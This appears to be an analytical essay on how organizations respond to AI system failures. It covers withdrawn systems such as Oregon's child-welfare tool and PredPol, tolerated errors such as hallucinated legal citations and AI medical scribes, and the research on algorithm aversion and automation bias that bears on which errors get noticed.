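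SyRI is easily confused with the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Johnson and colleagues seem to confuse them. They say the SyRI ruling concerned an algorithm that had falsely predicted fraud by thousands of residents, and they mention payments of €30,000 to each family. Those payments relate to the childcare scandal, which involved a different agency and a different system. The distinction matters because the scandal had identifiable victims of false accusations, while the SyRI case was about whether anyone could check the system.

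### Oregon's screening tool

A child welfare agency in Oregon withdrew a system after bad publicity about another organization's system. From 2018, workers on the state's child abuse hotline used a program called the Safety at Screening Tool when deciding whether to send a social worker. According to Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety Along the Life of a Case*, the tool combined the new report with a year and a half of records to estimate the chance that the child would be named in another report assigned for investigation within two years, and the chance that the child would go into substitute care in that time.

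In April 2022, the Associated Press published a story on a tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, similar to one used by Oregon's Department of Human Services (Willamette Week, 2022). Carnegie Mellon University researchers had found that the Allegheny tool flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations in its first years. US senator Ron Wyden of Oregon then asked the Oregon department about racial bias. On May 19, the department told staff by email that hotline workers would stop using its tool at the end of June.

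The concerns about racial bias that preceded the withdrawal of Oregon's tool came largely from Pennsylvania. Oregon had modeled its tool on the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, then restricted it to child welfare records and added a "fairness correction" intended to address racial bias. Later collections still record the case roughly as journalism ending the use of a biased algorithm. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 238* describes the tool as "discontinued following concerns of racial bias".

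*Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) quotes a state spokesman who gave another explanation, saying that officials had long been considering a change and that the algorithm wouldn't work with their new screening process. He declined to say more about why the department had replaced it or to discuss any disparities behind the decision, though the email to staff gave reducing disparities in investigations as a reason.

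Both accounts may be partly right. An agency already planning to replace a tool could well have moved sooner after a senator called. But nobody publicly showed that Oregon's tool had failed. The department may have reasoned sensibly from the failure of the tool it was modeled on, or it may have dropped a tool that worked better than that one. Anyone counting withdrawals as evidence of misbehavior would have to count this one without knowing whether the tool had misbehaved.

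### PredPol's second name

PredPol's history shows that evidence against a system doesn't necessarily reach its next customer. The Los Angeles police stopped using the product in 2020, and Palo Alto also dropped its contract. Yet public records requests revealed that the company still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many previously undisclosed.

After losing Los Angeles as a customer, the company renamed itself Geolitica and replaced its slogan, "The Predictive Policing Company", with "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023, SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property. Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking still maintains versions of the predictive policing algorithms. A city that bought them today might not realize that other cities had already stopped using them.

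Vendors have little reason to tell organizations about failures in their systems. Arkansas paid the full $460,000 settlement to three people whose home care its program had cut, while interRAI, the program's developer, paid nothing. Hundreds of others who lost hours of care in the same way received no compensation.

Withdrawal also often leaves old failures unexamined. In most of the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, the owner didn't reconsider decisions the system had already made. As far as the researchers knew, employers didn't rescreen rejected résumés, and agencies didn't reopen closed child welfare investigations. The British exam boards that replaced their algorithm's grades were an exception. Without a review of past decisions, nobody learns how many were wrong, so even a completed withdrawal may not establish how badly the system had behaved.

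### Bad news and better products in hospitals

These cases suggest that an organization's response depends on what kind of organization it is, but they differ too much to test this. Medicine allows a better comparison. *The When and Why of Abandonment* (Greenwood, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) studied how Florida hospitals gave up older coronary stents, the small tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open. Its data covered about two million patients admitted from 1995 to 2007, a period with three major changes in stent technology.

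A hospital might abandon a stent because a better one had appeared or because new information had cast doubt on whether the old one worked, a distinction close to Rogers's between replacement and disenchantment. For-profit hospitals switched to a better stent faster than nonprofit hospitals did, but they were no faster to abandon one whose efficacy was in doubt. Academic medical centers had the highest rates of abandonment in both situations. Differences between hospitals explained more of the variation in abandonment than differences between individual doctors did.

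Greenwood and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much weight each kind of hospital gives to scientific norms and to economic benefits. The newer stents also cost more, according to Smith Brain Trust's *Know When to Update Your Technology* (2018). A for-profit hospital may therefore have had a financial reason to adopt the better product quickly, but it had no such reason to act faster on bad news. If the same holds for AI, a company that is quick to replace its models with newer ones may not be quick to drop a model that turns out to be unreliable.

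The comparison with AI is far from exact. Doctors could consult published research on whether stents worked, and they could usually choose another treatment. An agency with a risk-scoring program often has neither good evidence about it nor a ready alternative. I expect these two gaps to make AI deployers slower to act on doubts than these hospitals were.

### Starting from public failures

Greenwood and colleagues could compare rates of abandonment because their data included hospitals that kept using an old stent. The collections of abandoned AI systems have no comparable group of organizations that kept their systems. They mostly start from failures and disputes that became public, which affects nearly everything we might want to learn from them.

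In Johnson and colleagues' study, 24 of 40 cases (60 percent) ended in abandonment, compared with 91 of 2,109 (about 4 percent) in the AIAAIC repository. The shares differ so much mainly because the researchers chose their cases differently. Johnson and colleagues looked for systems that organizations had abandoned or that critics had asked them to abandon, so a high share is unsurprising. AIAAIC accepts a much wider range of incidents and controversies, and its response column omits any withdrawals that its contributors missed. Neither figure is the probability that a failure leads to withdrawal.

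The same problem weakens the evidence that publicity leads organizations to withdraw systems. Redden and colleagues searched media reports for many of their cases, and Johnson and colleagues needed enough public documents to build a timeline. Systems without press coverage were therefore unlikely to be included, so finding coverage before a withdrawal is weak evidence that it contributed. Comparing the 24 abandoned systems with the 16 that were kept is fairer, since critics had campaigned publicly against all 40. Even in that comparison, the more visible criticism may have concerned the more serious failures.

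Hidden failures are the hardest to draw conclusions about, because they enter a collection of withdrawals only if somebody looks for them, as outside investigators did with Epic's sepsis model. If a collection contains 30 withdrawals over visible failures and 9 over hidden ones, hidden failures may be rarer, or people may miss more of them. The collection can't show which, because it leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

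A larger repository wouldn't solve this, because it would add more cases of the kind that people already notice. A larger survey of practitioners would find more of the quiet cancellations that journalists miss, but it wouldn't solve the problem either, because respondents can only report failures that they or their colleagues know about. If an agency's program had been giving slightly wrong scores for years without anyone noticing, the agency would honestly tell researchers that it had no reason to abandon the program.

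## Which failures are tolerated, and which are never noticed?

Organizations also keep systems they know to be faulty. Collections of withdrawals leave these out, as well as systems whose faults nobody has found. Better testing would help with undetected faults, but an organization that tolerates a known fault already has the evidence and has chosen to keep using the system.

### Invented citations in court filings

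Fake legal citations are probably the best-documented AI failure that organizations have noticed and tolerated. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and in 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which courts dealt with such material. It held 2,334 decisions in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

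Most of the American entries involve people representing themselves. On October 12, the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 587 that involved lawyers: 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025, 361 from 2026 and 1 undated.

The firms in the best-known cases changed their rules for using AI and kept using it. Gordon Rees, one of the largest American law firms, filed a bankruptcy brief with fabricated citations in 2025. The firm paid over $50,000 to put that right and told the court it had added a "cite checking policy". That December, another judge reprimanded it over AI-hallucinated citations. Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that by February 2026, opposing lawyers in a third case were accusing the firm of filing false citations again. Nobody has shown that AI produced the latest ones. The same partner worked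 on the second and third cases.

In April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge for a motion whose errors filled a three-page list, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Opposing lawyers had found the errors. In its letter, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm said that it had comprehensive AI policies but that the people who prepared the motion hadn't followed them.

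Judges often require corrective steps as well. One in Maine told a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). Another, in Pennsylvania, ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026). Meanwhile, more lawyers are using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

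Some firms may have replaced one AI product with another after an embarrassment, but outsiders would rarely know. The database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, so these public failures seldom count against a particular product. Buying a specialist product doesn't eliminate hallucinations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites tests published in 2025 in which legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time.

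The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but part of it may disappear as he finds more old decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and late November. If the quarterly counts use decision dates, at least 33 of those entries belong to earlier quarters, since the fourth has only 117.

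Less obvious errors may also be replacing fake cases. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks, who writes for a nonprofit that publishes court records, sorts AI's legal mistakes by what it takes to catch them. Anyone can catch a nonexistent case with a free lookup tool, but someone has to read a real case carefully to see that it doesn't support the argument. If a brief concedes a point that the client could have won, only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice. Charlotin says that his database doesn't track all fake citations, and it will miss an even larger share of needless concessions.

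### Invented text in medical notes

Medical transcription software also makes things up, but no opposing lawyer checks a doctor's notes. *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an Associated Press report, covers Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers told the reporters that Whisper invented chunks of text or whole sentences, some with racial commentary or violent rhetoric. Nabla built a medical note-taking tool on Whisper that more than 30,000 clinicians used, and estimated that it had transcribed 7 million medical conversations, according to The Verge's *Hospitals use a transcription tool powered by a hallucination-prone OpenAI model*.

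Both companies chose to repair their products. Nabla said it was addressing the problem, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that it used such findings in model updates (Fortune, 2024). Nabla's tool also erased the original audio, for what the company called data safety reasons, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in her notes could check it only against her memory.

Two very different estimates of how often the transcription tool invents text could reflect the same error rate. A University of Michigan researcher found made-up text in 80 percent of the transcripts he inspected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Concerns about medical note-taking tool raised after researcher discovers it invents things*. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found it in only about 1 percent of short audio clips. The recordings differed, but length alone could explain the gap. If each clip has an independent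 1 percent chance of containing made-up text, a recording as long as 160 clips has a 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰ chance of containing some, which is about 80 percent. A doctor who spot-checks a few lines of a long transcript would usually find nothing wrong.

The problem persisted in 2026, at least in Ontario. In May the province's auditor general published *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), which covered "AI scribes", programs that turn a consultation into a structured medical note. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine of 20 scribes had fabricated information and suggested changes to treatment plans, such as blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and 12 had recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. The provincial government had recommended these products to doctors.

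These results came from two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). They show that the fault was common across products, but not what share of real notes contain it. The auditor also found that doctors didn't have to confirm that they had checked a note, and recommended making this mandatory. The minister responsible for procurement replied that doctors make the final decisions on prescribing, according to CP24 (2026). His defense relies on doctors catching the errors, but the software didn't require them to confirm that they had checked.

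### Projects that continued despite doubts

People inside an organization may object to a system without being able to stop it. That seems to have happened with the five projects in Chappidi and Singh's survey that continued against a respondent's judgment. Besides the lease-reading tool, these were systems to summarize political press coverage, predict software bugs from troubleshooting logs, help manage security vulnerabilities and detect disease outbreaks.

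None of the five respondents gave an ethical or legal reason for stopping. Chappidi and Singh record development problems in three cases, a shortage of resources in three and stakeholder feedback in two. Similar doubts ended other projects in the survey, so the doubts alone don't explain which projects survived. In the lease case, the person with the doubts was advising a client who had already decided, which suggests one explanation. But the respondents judged these systems before or during development, and some of the systems may have turned out well.

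### BSI's 75 percent

Three in four organizations had an AI failure in the past year, and only 38 percent had an AI governance program, according to a survey by BSI, the British standards body. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) takes both figures from a companion study, *The cost of AI failure*, which *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) dates to October 2026. Mills adds that 47 percent had a formal process for managing AI incidents.

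BSI's 75 percent and the 74 percent of enterprises that told Sinch they had rolled back or shut down an AI agent don't show that nearly every failure leads to a rollback. Sinch's question covered any past governance failure in a customer-facing agent, while BSI asked about a single year and seems to have defined failure much more broadly. Even if the same companies had answered both surveys, a company with 50 failures and one rollback would count once in each.

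BSI's figure also depends on what organizations record. Only a third of the organizations in its 2025 research had a process for logging concerns or inaccuracies with AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. Executives at the rest could report only the failures they happened to hear about.

If close to three-quarters of organizations had a failure in a year when overall AI use was growing, it seems safe to conclude that most of them kept using AI in some form. They may still have dropped the systems that failed.

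### Epic's missed cases of sepsis

Some failures go unnoticed, so nobody has to decide whether to tolerate them. This was true of Epic's sepsis model until researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital was an Epic customer, compared its scores with what had happened to patients. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

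Researchers tested a sepsis-alert model on records from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, by criteria the researchers applied to the records independently of the model. At its alert threshold, the model flagged 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709, or 67 percent. It also flagged 6,128 stays without sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. Of the patients it correctly flagged, only 183 had not already received timely antibiotics.

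The researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients. When comparing a random patient who developed sepsis with a random patient who didn't, the model gave the first a higher score 63 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and Epic's own figures ranged from 76 to 83 percent. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals do before deploying the model. Tuning the alert threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, but it can't improve the 63 percent, which doesn't depend on any threshold.

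Doctors could see the false alarms and presumably learned to live with them, but the missed cases were much harder to notice. When a patient developed sepsis without an alert, her doctors saw a patient getting sicker, which happens in hospitals for other reasons too. To learn that the model was missing two-thirds of cases, somebody had to list every patient with sepsis and look up their scores. The study that did this came out in June 2021, two and a half years after the earliest scores it examined. Epic's redesigned version, described earlier, followed in 2022, so the 2021 figures don't apply to it.

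### Cost as a stand-in for illness

In another hospital case, the algorithm worked as designed. American health systems used it to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex needs. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that this assumption disadvantaged Black patients.

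The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the care program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year to treat than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore rated them as healthier than they were. If it had selected equally sick patients at the same rate regardless of race, the Black share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

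An audit comparing the program's predictions with actual costs would have missed the bias, because the program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. The researchers found the bias only by comparing the program's scores with a measure of health, which the program wasn't predicting. They published their findings in October 2019, more than five years after the hospital had begun scoring patients.

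The developer confirmed the result in its own national data on 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost. In that experiment, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score fell by 84 percent. This was another repair, and a hospital that had simply canceled its contract might have bought a rival product that also predicted costs and had the same bias.

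### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can also misjudge a tool they use all day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, July 2025) reports an experiment run in early 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asked 16 experienced open-source programmers to list tasks in projects they had worked on for about five years on average, then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

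Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a plausible range from 2 to 39 percent longer. The programmers had seen many individual failures, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's code suggestions, but they couldn't see the total effect. AI coding assistants had been on general sale for about three years by then, and nearly all the programmers had used language models before.

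The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and described it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten programmers from the original study took about 18 percent less time with AI, though the estimate ranged from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, with a range that also included no effect.

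METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. As people come to depend on a tool, it gets harder to find anyone willing to work without it for comparison. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. But the programmers had believed in a speedup from the start and would presumably have kept the tools in either year, so their continued use couldn't have shown when the belief became true.

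### What makes a known failure bearable

Correcting an AI error often looks easy. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, and a doctor can delete a wrong sentence. This seems to make people tolerate errors even when nobody corrects them, as Gordon Rees's repeat offenses and Ontario's unchecked notes suggest. Rules that require checking can increase this tolerance, because managers who issue them may feel they have dealt with the problem.

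The person who decides to keep the system also tends not to be the one it hurts. If a note records the wrong drug, the patient bears the risk. If a brief cites a fake case, the opposing side pays a lawyer to search for it, though courts sometimes make the firm responsible reimburse that cost. Critics called for Jordan's government to abandon Takaful, a program that allocates cash transfers, but it was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote. The people who might lose money through its errors had no power to turn it off.

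Large benefits are a more respectable reason to tolerate errors, but they are hard for the people using the tool to verify. METR's programmers estimated how much they had benefited, and their estimate was wrong. A clinic that has given every doctor an AI scribe has a similar problem, because it no longer has doctors who write their own notes to compare against. It can count the errors it finds, but it can't tell whether its doctors would have made more errors or finished later without the software.

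### When toleration is reasonable

All the same, people put up with errors from colleagues, reference books and older software, and they are usually right to. Whether an AI tool is worth its errors depends on what it saves and what the errors cost. Let *b* be the benefit of using it for one task, *c* the cost of checking the output, *p* the chance of an error, *q* the share of errors that checking catches, *r* the cost of fixing an error once caught, and *h* the harm from one that gets through. Using the tool is worthwhile if

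*b* > *c* + *p*[*qr* + (1 − *q*)*h*]

A firm can be worse off if it withdraws an AI tool because the tool often makes errors. Suppose a tool saves a lawyer three hours on a brief, but checking its work takes an hour. In this invented example, one brief in five contains an error, checking catches 95 percent of errors, fixing one takes 15 minutes, and missing one does harm equivalent to 50 hours of work. Errors then reduce the saving by about half an hour per brief on average, so the tool still saves almost an hour and a half after checking.

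If checking catches only half the errors, the same tool loses three hours per brief overall. But if the firm bears only a tenth of the harm, and clients, opponents and the court bear the rest, the tool again saves the firm about an hour and a half. The firm then has no reason to stop using it.

The legal record gives some support for tolerating AI errors. Charlotin told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented hallucination cases among roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. This rate understates the risk, because most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI, and nobody knows how many fake citations went unchallenged. People representing themselves may have no legal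 help other than a chatbot, so even one with a fairly high error rate could leave them better off.

Tolerating failures is much easier to defend when the organization has some idea of *p* and *q*. A law firm can estimate them by checking every citation in a sample of its briefs, which might take a few days. Hospitals that used Epic's model had no such shortcut for estimating how many cases it missed, which took a study of 38,455 hospital stays.

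## Why do visible errors count for more than subtle ones?

An organization can react only to the failures that somebody notices. Over any period, their expected number is

noticed failures = cases × failure rate × detection rate

A system with rare but obvious failures can therefore look much worse than one with common but hidden failures. Suppose that two systems each handle 10,000 cases, and that an organization withdraws a system once people notice three failures. The figures below are invented.

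| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Failures in 10,000 cases | 10 | 200 |
| Detection rate | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected number of noticed failures | 5 | 0.2 |
| Probability of withdrawal | about 0.88 | about 0.001 |

B fails twenty times as often as A, but the organization is more than 700 times as likely to withdraw A. The last row uses the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur. If people notice λ failures on average, the chance that they notice at least three is

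P(withdrawal) = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2)

This assumes that noticed failures occur independently and at a constant rate, but real ones often don't. A bad update can cause dozens of failures in an afternoon, and people who have noticed one failure tend to look for others, which raises the detection rate. Looking for others could expose B, but only after someone notices a first failure, and the chance of that in 10,000 cases is only about 18 percent.

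Suppose an outsider knows that an organization uses one of these systems and thinks it is equally likely to be A or B. After 10,000 cases, the system is still in service. A survives that long about 12 percent of the time and B nearly always does, so the odds are now about eight to one that the system is B, the worse one. A truly reliable system would have survived too, and the outsider could not tell it from B using the record of noticed failures.

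### What a clean record rules out

People often infer that a system is reliable because they have checked its work and found nothing wrong. Statisticians judge how much this shows with a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If *n* checked cases contain no failures, a failure rate of up to about 3/*n* is still plausible at 95 percent confidence. This limit is the failure rate *p* that would produce no failures in *n* cases only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

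A manager who checks 100 outputs and finds no errors can't rule out a failure rate of 3 percent. System B, which fails 2 percent of the time, would pass such a check about 13 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 outputs without an error.

The rule also assumes that checks catch every failure. If they catch only a share *d*, the limit rises to 3/(*nd*). At B's detection rate of one in 1,000, a failure rate of 30 percent would still be plausible after 10,000 cases without a noticed failure. Years of use without complaints may therefore be very weak evidence that a system is reliable if its users can't recognize its mistakes.

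### Dropping an algorithm after seeing it err

The organization in the example counts the failures it notices and follows a rule. People may react more strongly than that, especially when a machine makes the mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants. The task in three experiments was to use business students' application data to predict how well they had done, and in the other two it was to predict US states' rankings by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether to tie a cash bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's, usually their own.

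In four of the experiments, the researchers first randomly assigned participants to four groups. For a set of practice cases, one group saw the model's forecasts, another saw human forecasts, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Participants who saw forecasts also saw the correct answers, so they could see every error.

The model outperformed people in every experiment. Human forecasters' average error was 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's on the students and 90 to 97 percent larger on the airline passengers. But seeing the model perform made people less likely to bet on it. In the largest experiment, 57 percent of participants who hadn't seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 43 percent of those who had, according to the counts in *Reproducing the original findings*, a re-analysis of the data. Seeing the larger human errors made no significant difference to the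 choice. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human forecaster perform, and 610 of them saw the model do better.

Unrealistic expectations may partly explain why participants forgave human errors more readily than the model's. In the largest experiment, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it got 6. They also overestimated how well people would do, so high expectations alone don't explain the difference.

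These participants were abandoning the better forecaster, which is a problem for anyone hoping to learn about AI systems from withdrawals. An organization that drops a system after an embarrassing mistake may likewise be going back to a method that makes more mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues also expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see.

### Later evidence on algorithm aversion

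Later research provides better evidence that people react to visible errors than that they dislike algorithms in general. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people also relied less on an algorithm's advice after seeing it err. The paper suggests that people expect too much of algorithms at first and doubt that algorithms can learn from mistakes.

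The general dislike of AI seems weak. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person responding to a human would be more favorable than one responding to AI only about 56 percent of the time. They found that the aversion depends on context, is changing quickly, and often reflects how researchers study it.

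MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another meta-analysis, covering more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and the task didn't call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. When either condition failed, they preferred humans. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when participants evaluated answers to economic questions. But these results concern whether people prefer AI to humans, and people who willingly start using a tool can still drop it after a bad mistake.

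Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram from a text prompt, of which one, three or five failed. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. They bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

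Errors reduced reliance, but not by much. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, its value to them would have fallen from 45 cents to 25. Their bids fell by about 6 cents, which looks more like underreaction than aversion. Participants had to write their own prompts, though, so doubts about their own skill may have lowered the bids in every group and blurred the differences.

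Anthis and colleagues had also predicted that failures on easy diagrams would put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that can't draw three connected boxes looks foolish. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants saw every failure of both kinds, so the result suggests that obvious errors may do more damage to a system's reputation mainly because more people notice them, and less because people find foolish mistakes especially offensive.

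### Missing the errors of a reliable system

Researchers who study pilots and other operators have long worried about the opposite reaction, "automation complacency," in which people monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. It is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

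| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers got fewer than half of these cases right. The experiment compared correct and incorrect suggestions given to the same readers, so it doesn't show how much the opening run of correct ones contributed. The product was also fictional, and radiologists might respond differently to a tool they have used for months.

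Differences in feedback probably explain much of why the forecasters abandoned a good model over small errors while the radiologists followed a supposed AI into large ones. The forecasters learned the right answer after each practice case. A radiologist at work usually has to wait for a biopsy or a later scan, and when she accepts a wrong suggestion, she doesn't recognize it as an error. These results can therefore be consistent with algorithm aversion, because people can judge a model harshly for the errors they notice and still miss most of its errors.

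*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to confirm independently. It also describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than without it.

### Do people catch a language model's errors?

Several recent experiments have measured this by planting errors in a model's output. In one of the simplest, reported in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. The puzzles can be solved without outside information, but a quick intuition tends to mislead. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly.

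In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones, according to Futurism, so they were only a little more likely to follow good advice than bad. Access to the chatbot also made participants more confident, even though about half its answers were wrong, according to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

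Trusting a chatbot on a short logic puzzle is sensible outside the laboratory, because current models rarely get such puzzles wrong and checking every answer would waste a lot of time. But people who trust the answers for this reason will miss most of the errors.

Professional training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9 percent with sound recommendations and 73.3 percent with the flawed set, a gap of 14 points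 after adjustment. If the errors didn't affect accuracy on the other three cases, the gap on the flawed ones must have been about 28 points. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors would have avoided the errors by not looking at the recommendations.

Another study comes closer to giving a detection rate. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, and PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) puts the range at 13 to 15, which means 25 to 35 percent of the doctors addressed any given error. The doctors sent 35 to 45 percent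 of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75 percent of them considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error.

The study was small, with twenty doctors and four errors. Its patients were also simulated, so doctors may take more care in practice, where patients can be harmed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence from a randomized trial of a chatbot called PreA in real clinics. A program trained to distinguish notes written with PreA's help from those written without it did little better than chance, which is decent evidence that the doctors weren't adopting PreA's assessments wholesale. But this doesn't show whether they caught PreA's errors, and copying would have been hard to detect if PreA mostly agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway.

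*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how users respond when an AI advisor is wrong. It distinguishes being skeptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and few measured skepticism or checking directly. A user who ignores a wrong answer may have found the error or may not have trusted the tool, and only a user who found the error would produce a report that anyone could act on. The share of users who detect errors could therefore be lower than the share who avoid being misled.

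### Quality that buyers can't judge

The researchers in these experiments knew the right answers and could tell participants afterwards, but ordinary customers may never find out. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term "credence good" for a product whose quality the buyer can't judge reliably even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* contrasts such products with clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it. Car repair is a standard example of a credence good, because a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether the garage replaced a part that was fine.

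Many requests to language models are like the car repair. A tenant who asks whether her lease allows subletting can judge at once whether the answer is quick, clear and polite. But she may never learn whether it was right, because her landlord may never object.

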